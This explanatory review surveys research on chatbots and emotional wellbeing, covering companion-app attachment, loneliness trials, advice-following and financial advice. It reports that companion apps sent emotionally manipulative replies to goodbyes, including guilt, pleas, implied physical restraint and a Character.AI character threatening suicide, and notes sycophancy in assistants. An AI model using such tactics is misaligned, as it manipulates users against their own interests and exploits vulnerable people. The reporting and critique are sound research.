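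The interviews show that such messages occur, including in general-purpose assistants, which six of the 16 people had used. They do not show how common the messages are or how much each feature adds to a bond. Some interviewees had posted publicly about their relationships, and casual users may have quite different experiences. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour the companies intended. In the most extreme case, a character on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when a young woman tried to leave. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill figure from a book, but the company ran the service that sent her the message.

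### What happens when a user says goodbye

Pressure on a user who is leaving is easier to measure because the user announces that they are going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers independently judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

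The researchers counted manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted that the user would miss something, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

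Many users never see these messages because they close the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. If those shares held for the five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share would be higher for long conversations, since people said goodbye more often in them.

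De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

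| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages people sent, which was close to zero after the neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average.

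The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies, often to object. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

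The hint of one more thing to say worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to require an existing bond. The experiments do not show that it creates one either, because they did not measure whether people came back the next day or felt more attached. An extra minute and a half of conversation is also far from dependence. The last column of the table suggests that the needy and forceful replies may even drive people away. The hint showed no such effect, although readers recognised it as manipulative, so a company that tested replies only for their effect on use would have reason to keep it. All of the participants were new to the chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react to a plea with guilt, which had no measurable effect in these experiments.

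### When a company changes the chatbot

Users can also lose a chatbot without choosing to, when a company suddenly alters or withdraws a model, and their reactions give some idea of how attached they had become. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Gazette*, describes De Freitas and colleagues' analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts about two such changes. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than the earlier GPT-4o.

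The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some of this was probably ordinary customer anger, especially among Replika subscribers who had lost a feature they were paying for. But posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts about the loss of an attachment also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

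Those last percentages apply only to posts that already expressed a loss, so they don't show what share of all users suffered. Nobody clinically assessed the people posting, and upset people had more reason to post than those who barely noticed the update. Even so, the ChatGPT posts show that a general-purpose assistant can matter enough to some people that they grieve over it. They also show that an update that reduces flattery, a suspected cause of everyday harm, can distress people who had come to rely on the older model's warmth.

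De Freitas told the *Gazette* that the danger is that users become vulnerable to emotional harm from a company's decisions. He did not know how much the users' own circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, explained their reactions, but he suspected that the apps' design also played a part.

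## Does regular use make people lonelier or less well?

A user can be attached to a chatbot, and grieve when a company changes it, without being worse off for having used it. Findings on loneliness and wellbeing depend heavily on when researchers measure them. People tend to feel less lonely straight after a conversation. After two to four weeks of daily conversations, most trials find little lasting change. Surveys covering a year link using chatbots for company with more loneliness or lower wellbeing, but the links are weak and could run in either direction.

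### A quarter of an hour of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion built on GPT-3, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They told another group that the chatbot was a person, and analysed only the 37% who believed it. Before and after the 15 minutes, everyone rated statements such as "I feel left out", which gave a loneliness score out of 100.

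| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the chatbot or another participant (effect size d close to 0.25 for each). De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than watching YouTube. But the other person was a stranger from the same recruitment site, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can match a friend. The advantage over YouTube is also uncertain. Viewers' loneliness fell by 3 points, just short of statistical significance, and in groups this small the difference between 3 and 7 points could well be due to chance.

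The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check. Being asked the same loneliness questions twice may have confused them, but the results held with these people included. Repeating the questions also makes it easy for participants to guess the study's purpose, but a later experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards also found a benefit. Another experiment compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a program that could do only basic tasks. Relief from loneliness depended partly on how competently the program handled the conversation, and more on whether users felt heard.

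De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief lasts by having people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. Among the 314 people who finished the week of chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20), and it fell after each day's session.

The chatbot users apparently did not arrive less lonely each day than people who never chatted, as they would have if that relief had carried over. The control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth, close to the chatbot users' scores before their conversations. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, at least as fast in the control group. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%, compared with 14%), and some of them may have left because the conversations weren't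 helping. The experiment is good evidence that a conversation can make people less lonely that evening, but it offers little sign that the effect lasts until the next day.

A trial with new university students had a similar result. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-semester students each either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students' bad moods eased right after they talked to the chatbot, but these brief improvements did not make them less lonely over the two weeks. First-semester students are well placed to benefit from human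 contact, since a stranger on the same campus may become a friend. The trial can't show whether a chatbot would do more for people with fewer such chances, such as a housebound eighty-year-old.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

The 981-person trial that found a shift in people's preferences towards confiding in AI was mainly a study of wellbeing. Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant one of the three kinds of topic and one of three ways to use ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot.

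The original report, from March 2025, described several small differences between the conditions. MIT Media Lab's summary of it links personal conversations to more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, to lower dependence. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The original analysis compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which can hide or distort an effect. If an engaging voice made people talk for twice as long and the extra time made them lonelier, a comparison of people who talked equally long would miss that harm. The slightly lower dependence among people with personal topics, reported in the previous section, comes from the original analysis and should be treated as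 unconfirmed.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can test whether voice and topic make a difference, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT is good or bad for people. If ChatGPT had made everyone a little lonelier regardless of voice or topic, the nine groups would still have had similar results.

The finding that drew most attention was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or who tended to form strong attachments in relationships, also fared worse on some measures. But the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation. A break-up in the second week could lead someone both to have long conversations with the chatbot and to feel lonely in the fourth. Heavy use may also have harmed people,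 for example by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. The data fit both explanations, and MIT Media Lab acknowledges that the study's design cannot show whether usage or personal traits caused the outcomes.

A larger British trial tested the effects of warmth more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works out a reply. The researchers trained another list that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to those numbers and less so when subtracted. They applied it at different strengths to make five versions of the same model. The warmest version expressed emotion and interest in the user and claimed experiences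 of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

Participants filled in standard questionnaires before and after the month. The researchers combined the questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into an emotional health score, and those on loneliness and social contact into a social health score. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) between people with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and social health differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a small average effect of 0.2. Memory made no difference to either score.

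The topic of conversation did make a slight difference. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (from 0.01 to 0.11). If scores followed a bell curve, about 52% of the emotional group would be below the politics group's average.

Emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone. Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people from the same pool talked to the chatbot once and then not again for a month. People who discussed emotional matters every weekday were no worse off than this group, and those who discussed politics were slightly better off. The researchers suggest that the time spent on emotional conversations might have done more good if spent on something else. But they did not assign people at random between the two studies, so the groups may have differed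 from the start.

The same trial suggests why people might keep using a chatbot that does them no lasting good. Participants at first found the warm, relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The lift in mood after a conversation with a warm chatbot shrank as well. Yet sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and people with the warmer versions became more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person fell into that group. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a sign of dependency forming. That seems too strong, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew they were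 about to lose access, and people are often sad to finish things that were never a problem.

### An app meant to improve wellbeing

The chatbots in these trials mostly just talked, but Sunnie, the chatbot in the wellbeing app Flourish, asks how the user feels, talks for a few minutes and then suggests an exercise, such as writing down three good things, taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American colleges to either receive the app for six weeks or go on a waiting list.

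By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging and resilience also rose. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of meaning, relationships and self-acceptance) declined in the waiting-list group but stayed stable among students with the app. The team found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

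These gains are small, and the statistical support for them is modest. The team looked at about a dozen outcomes, and for each benefit, the chance of seeing a result at least as strong without any real effect was between 2% and 5%. Luck could explain any one of the benefits, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. A waiting list also does not control for expectations, so students may have reported better wellbeing because they knew they had received a wellbeing app. Only 43% of the students given the app used it for the recommended two days a week throughout, though the analysis rightly counted everyone who had received it.

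Some of the researchers also have a conflict of interest. Cachia and Zhao work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares. Co-authors without such ties led recruitment and data collection, and the team published its data and code. The conflict is also relevant to an earlier finding, because De Freitas led the test of six companion apps in which Flourish was the only one that never sent a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

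Even if the benefits are real, they may not come from talking to a chatbot. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the social gains came partly from the app encouraging users to do things with other people. That would fit the student trial, in which texting another person reduced loneliness and talking to a supportive chatbot did not.

### Surveys of people who chose a chatbot

Trials often give chatbots to people who might never have sought one out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

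People who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But the 11.8% of users who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing than the others, by about half a standard deviation (−0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Companionship and other uses overlap, though, since nearly half of those who gave another main reason still described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

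Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from the AI, so low wellbeing may have led to companionship use rather than the reverse. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is therefore stronger than a survey taken at a single moment can support. Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that the link between having few close contacts and lower wellbeing was stronger among companionship users than among other users.

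Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, however, chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection, though people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

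Both results could be true. A feeling of isolation can deepen within weeks, while a circle of friends takes longer to shrink. But a single question is a noisier measure than a full questionnaire, so the link with isolation may be less reliable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, and finds it more surprising and important that AI use may worsen loneliness. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which means they had not committed to a single test in advance. A common cause, such as a move to a new city, could also explain both changes.

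A chatbot can apparently meet some of a person's need for closeness without changing how lonely they are in the rest of their life, so users who say it helps them may be right even when their loneliness scores do not change. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. Most used a general-purpose assistant. Users with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness.

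### A year with Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. The researchers conclude that sustained social use of the app was associated with lower wellbeing and that less time with other people mainly explained the link, but their figures support only a weaker conclusion.

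The wellbeing score was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, on statements such as "I am satisfied with my life", "I feel lonely" (reverse-scored) and one about having people who give support. The measures of chatbot use were its intensity, how far it served as companionship, and how freely people disclosed personal things. Intensity included both daily time and feelings, such as being sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

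If chatbot use gradually lowers wellbeing, people who use it heavily at the start should have lower wellbeing a year later than light users who started with the same wellbeing. The direct links between initial use and later wellbeing were −0.03 for intensity, −0.03 for companionship and −0.04 for disclosure, and none was distinguishable from zero. A value of −0.03 means that someone whose use was one standard deviation higher at the start had wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, given the same initial wellbeing and the same use at the end.

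The researchers then tested whether early use was linked to later wellbeing indirectly, through continued use. People who used the app heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily a year later, and people who used it heavily a year later had lower wellbeing at that point. Multiplying the two links gives an indirect effect of −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for each of the other two measures, all just statistically significant. Judging from the spread of the six separate ratings, wellbeing scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so −0.03 amounts to about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, which is too small for people to notice in themselves.

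Timing is a bigger problem than size, because the part of the indirect route that involves lower wellbeing compares answers people gave in the same survey. A user who loses his job eleven months in might feel low, stay at home and spend his evenings on Character.AI. In the follow-up he would report heavy use and poor wellbeing, just as he would if the app had caused the trouble. Adjusting for his initial wellbeing wouldn't help, because he was fine then.

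Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating how much people might have used the app between the surveys. They mixed each person's initial and later use in varying proportions, added random noise and reran the analysis. The link between use and wellbeing remained negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the initial survey. That pattern would appear whether recent use does the harm or recent unhappiness leads to more use. The simulation adds no data from the months between surveys, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

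Of the original sample, 743 people (63%) did not return for the follow-up. Most were no longer active on Prolific, the site the researchers used for recruitment, but intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to return. The follow-up therefore lost many of the people who used the app a lot and were doing well. Such people would produce a positive link between intensity and wellbeing, like the one in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, so their absence may be one reason the link turned negative.

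The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which uses each person's initial survey answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results accordingly. It can account for differences recorded in that survey. For anything else, such as a new relationship that made someone lose interest in both the app and the surveys, it relies on assumptions that nobody can check. Dropout also makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 at the start and 4.41 at follow-up, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, who tended to be less happy to begin with.

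Another 108 of those who returned had stopped using the app, and the researchers set their later use to zero. That would be wrong for anyone who had switched to another chatbot. The results were similar without these 108 people, so this choice probably matters less than the dropout.

### What remains of displacement

Displacement is the most plausible route from a pleasant conversation to a lonelier life, because an hour spent with a chatbot cannot also go to a friend. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a question in the follow-up about how much time people spent with others in person. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. One standard deviation more time with people went with 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. The part of the link that runs through time with people is the product of the two:

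−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024,

or about 0.03 points on the wellbeing scale. After the researchers accounted for time with people, a link of −0.06 between intensity and wellbeing remained. Time with people thus accounts for less than a third of the total of about −0.08. Zhang and colleagues say that it mainly explains the total because the remaining −0.06 was no longer statistically significant. But an estimate that could be zero is not the same as zero, and this one is more than twice as large as the part that goes through other people.

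The researchers asked only once how much time participants spent with other people, so they can't show that this time fell. A man who sees others for twenty minutes a day may have done so for years before he opened the app. Three of the six wellbeing statements also concern loneliness, belonging and support, so some link between wellbeing and time with people is expected because the measure partly covers social connection.

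Trials show little sign that chatbot use displaces socialising within a month. Fang and colleagues found that neither voice nor topic significantly affected how much people socialised, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial a warm chatbot did not harm social health. But participants in both trials talked to a chatbot for only a few minutes a day. That time may come out of scrolling, while a user who spends three hours a day has to take the time from something more substantial.

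Surveys may also miss some of the human contact that chatbots replace. The question in the Character.AI follow-up covered only time spent in person, so someone who used to phone a friend in the evening and now tells a chatbot about her day would give the same answer as before. Her friend also loses a conversation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such losses could spread through families and communities if enough people made the same switch. None of these studies measured the wellbeing of users' friends and relatives.

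Given the evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that heavy chatbot use replaces contact with other people, but studies have not shown that chatbots reduce such contact on average.

### Who is likely to gain or lose?

Many of the conflicting results come from different comparisons. A chatbot did better than 15 minutes of sitting alone, which itself made people lonelier. It did no better than writing one sentence a day and worse than texting a fellow student. All of this can be true of the same chatbot. The most relevant comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done, such as sitting alone at three in the morning with nobody to call, or phoning a sister.

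These results don't show that companion apps are more harmful than general-purpose assistants, because the studies differed in design as well as in product. The worst results come from Character.AI users, who had chosen the app themselves and were not randomly assigned to anything, while the reassuring ones come from trials of ordinary language models. App store reviews suggest that people who choose companion apps may be very different from those who use general-purpose assistants. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Most of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness were positive, which is at least as consistent with the app comforting lonely people as with it making people lonely. A fair comparison would assign similar people to a companion app and to an assistant for several months.

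People seem most likely to benefit if they are alone at the time, use a chatbot briefly and do not expect it to solve their loneliness. A product that encourages users to connect with other people may help more, though the main evidence for that comes from a trial by researchers with a stake in the app. Harm seems most likely for people who use a chatbot heavily for company, confide a great deal in it, think of it as a friend and have few others to turn to. The evidence for this risk is correlational, and many of these people would be struggling even without a chatbot. These signs are therefore more useful for deciding whom to ask about their wellbeing than for predicting who will get worse.

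The near-zero averages do not rule out a badly affected minority. If a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one, lowered the emotional health of one user in twenty by one standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, about the smallest drop that Kirk and colleagues' trial could exclude.

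## Is chatbot advice good, and does following it help?

When Ruth had doubts about her job application, the chatbot told her there was no shame in waiting. The reply was kind and may have been right. But a careers adviser would probably have asked what her doubts were, when the application was due and whether she had felt the same about earlier applications. The chatbot asked none of this, so it would have given the same reply to someone who was sensibly cautious and to someone who had talked herself out of every promotion for ten years.

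Advice can be poor in several ways without being dangerous. It may rest on one side of a story, as it did with Ruth's sister. The chatbot may fail to ask a question that would have changed its answer, or suggest new things to do when dropping an old one would help more. Even correct advice can lead to a bad decision if the user left out an important fact, misread the reply or stopped reading halfway. Researchers can see little of this in transcripts, so the more useful studies track what people do with the advice or estimate what would happen if they followed it.

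### How many people follow it?

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, followed up with people two to three weeks after they had received advice. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, talk to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation in that area.

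The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine conditions. Eight of these covered every combination of three choices about the chatbot's instructions. The first was whether to stress safety, drawing on methods from psychological therapy, or include little about it. The second was whether to have the chatbot give concrete steps or general advice. The third was whether to include the participant's personal details and survey answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest instead of a problem. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

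Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for concrete steps made a reliable difference.

These are people's own reports, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway. The hobby group's conversations also contained suggestions, roughly four for every ten exchanges, and well over half of that group said they had acted on them. Much of the advice-following in the trial may therefore reflect participants' general willingness to try what a chatbot suggests, or to say they had.

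People did not follow advice less often when more was at stake. A language model rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes. People with the most severe problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still followed it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users fail to adjust their reliance on a chatbot to the possible consequences, and that developers should provide safeguards rather than depend on users' discretion.

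The case for safeguards is reasonable, but the figures do not show that users were careless. Advice to see a doctor about a lump, for example, has high stakes, and most people should follow it. It would be a mistake for users to follow bad advice as readily as good advice, but the trial could not test whether they did, because almost none of the advice was clearly bad. Most participants also brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

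The effect of personal details was small, but Luettgau and colleagues think it could be larger in real use, where an assistant may remember hundreds of conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

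### Did the advice make people feel better?

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed a hobby, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Such scores usually have a spread of about 1, so any lasting difference between the groups was probably small. Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether a minority of participants had been badly affected. About 6% to 8% had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up, but the rates were similar in all nine conditions.

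People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, and the difference was at least as large in the hobby group. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may already have been more likely to feel better three weeks later, whatever the suggestion was.

The trial shows only that discussing a personal problem with a chatbot for 20 minutes did no more for wellbeing than discussing something like gardening with one, not that chatbot advice is useless. Like the four-week ChatGPT trial, it had no group without a chatbot, such as people who thought the problem over alone, rang a friend or saw a counsellor. Scores in both groups returned to roughly where they had started, which makes a large benefit or harm from either conversation unlikely. But general wellbeing scores can miss the benefits of advice. A tenant who learned how to get a deposit back might be £900 better off and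 still give the same answers about mood, sleep and social life.

Participants also received safer advice than ordinary users of GPT-4o would have done. The researchers had trained a small language model to recognise harmful advice, using replies that clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors had graded. It checked each message before the participant saw it, and if it flagged one, the chatbot wrote another. When the researchers read the flagged messages afterwards, they judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages had contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one. If every conversation carried that same risk, someone who had ten of them would have a chance of

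1 − (1 − 0.0096)^10 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%, of seeing such a message.

The low rate is good evidence that GPT-4o seldom gave blatantly bad advice on everyday problems, but much weaker evidence that it seldom gave subtly bad advice. The researchers reviewed only messages that the filter had flagged, so the 0.09% excludes anything it missed. The professionals had often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, and the researchers removed the most disputed examples before training the filter. They also left out the middle of the five grades of harm, and trained the filter to tell the two lowest grades from the two highest. Such a filter would probably not have flagged the reply that told Ruth there was no shame in waiting.

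### Better than the best of Reddit

People who compare single replies side by side tend to rate chatbot advice highly. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, where people ask for help with problems such as sticking to a routine. For each post, the researchers collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. 161 people then judged the replies without knowing their source.

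Raters judged replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to be more effective, clearer, more supportive and better tailored to the person than the top-voted comments. The chatbots' lead grew when raters imagined someone following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure, although GPT-5's replies seemed slightly less sycophantic.

Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. The raters were online workers who reported jobs such as teacher, personal trainer, counsellor or human resources officer. They may also have favoured thoroughness. In a follow-up study of 25 of the posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. Reddit comments that a language model revised on its own averaged 317 words, and raters ranked them best overall. Raters ranked last the versions that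 the model revised using raters' suggestions and kept to about 120 words.

Nobody in these studies tried the advice, and the researchers did not assess whether it was safe. A person who struggles to keep one new habit may do worse with eight well-organised steps than with a blunt sentence from a stranger who had the same problem. But the results do show that forum advice, the usual alternative, is not very impressive. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a forum probably loses little in quality, though they lose contact with other people.

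### More things to do

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot she is worn out. It might suggest a walk at lunchtime, a gratitude journal and a fixed bedtime. All three are harmless, but she might get more rest if she stopped taking on other people's shifts.

*People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) found this tendency to add across eight studies of people and chatbots. In 121 Reddit comments that gave advice on anxiety or depression, commenters suggested an average of about 1.9 things to start or do more of and 0.2 things to stop or do less of. In 800 replies to short descriptions of people with such symptoms, GPT-4o also suggested far more additions than removals, even when all the habits described were harmful in themselves, such as gambling.

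People who advised on similar cases of harmful habits suggested about as many things to stop as things to start. This comparison, which makes GPT-4o look worse than people, is uneven. The people had a lesson on the difference between the two kinds of advice, and their form had five spaces for things to stop, placed before the spaces for things to start, while GPT-4o received only an open question.

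Additive advice is not necessarily worse than advice to cut something out. People in one of the studies rated it more effective and more feasible, and said they would be more willing to follow it themselves. Barry and Adelina did not test which kind helps more. They worry that the suggestions pile up, and in the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025), Barry says they can make mental health feel like "an endless list of chores".

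*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, a study of the same bias in people and GPT models, describes some likely causes. Additions come to mind more easily than removals, and people tend to associate "more" with "better". People suggest removals more often when the instructions mention them, so users could try asking a chatbot what they might stop doing. Adelina proposes that developers build such questions into the chatbot.

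### Sound saving habits and some expensive mistakes

Economists at least have a common standard for advice about money, based on life-cycle theory. Roughly, people should save when their income is high so they can keep their spending fairly steady after a job loss or in retirement. They should also spread their investments widely and take less risk as they age.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against this standard. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people who lived through pay rises, unemployment and swings in the stock market. For each year of a simulated person's life, they took a message from a real person in a similar position, added the simulated person's finances and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second language model turned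 the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

Following the advice would bring most people closer to the theory than they are now. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the messages had less than that. Almost everyone in the simulation invested in the stock market, mostly through broad funds instead of single companies or cryptocurrency, and reduced their share of stocks after 45. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

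The chatbot also raised important matters that users had overlooked. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that 83% of replies discussed liquidity, or how easily people can get at their money, though only 6% of users had mentioned it.

GPT-5.2 made several specific mistakes. After a job loss, it advised people to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, which defeats much of the purpose of having savings. It told retired people to draw on their money too slowly, often by a fixed rule such as 3% or 4% a year. It also tended not to suggest rebalancing when price changes shifted the mix of someone's investments. For example, someone with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds has 60% in stocks. If the stocks rise by 50%, they make up $90,000 of $130,000, or 69%, and an adviser would normally suggest moving some money back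 into bonds.

Some of these choices are mistakes only according to the theory. A person who loses a job and fears a long search may prefer to cut spending early, and many human advisers recommend the same withdrawal rules. Still, a retired couple who follow such a rule may give up holidays they could easily afford, and no single reply would seem like bad advice to them.

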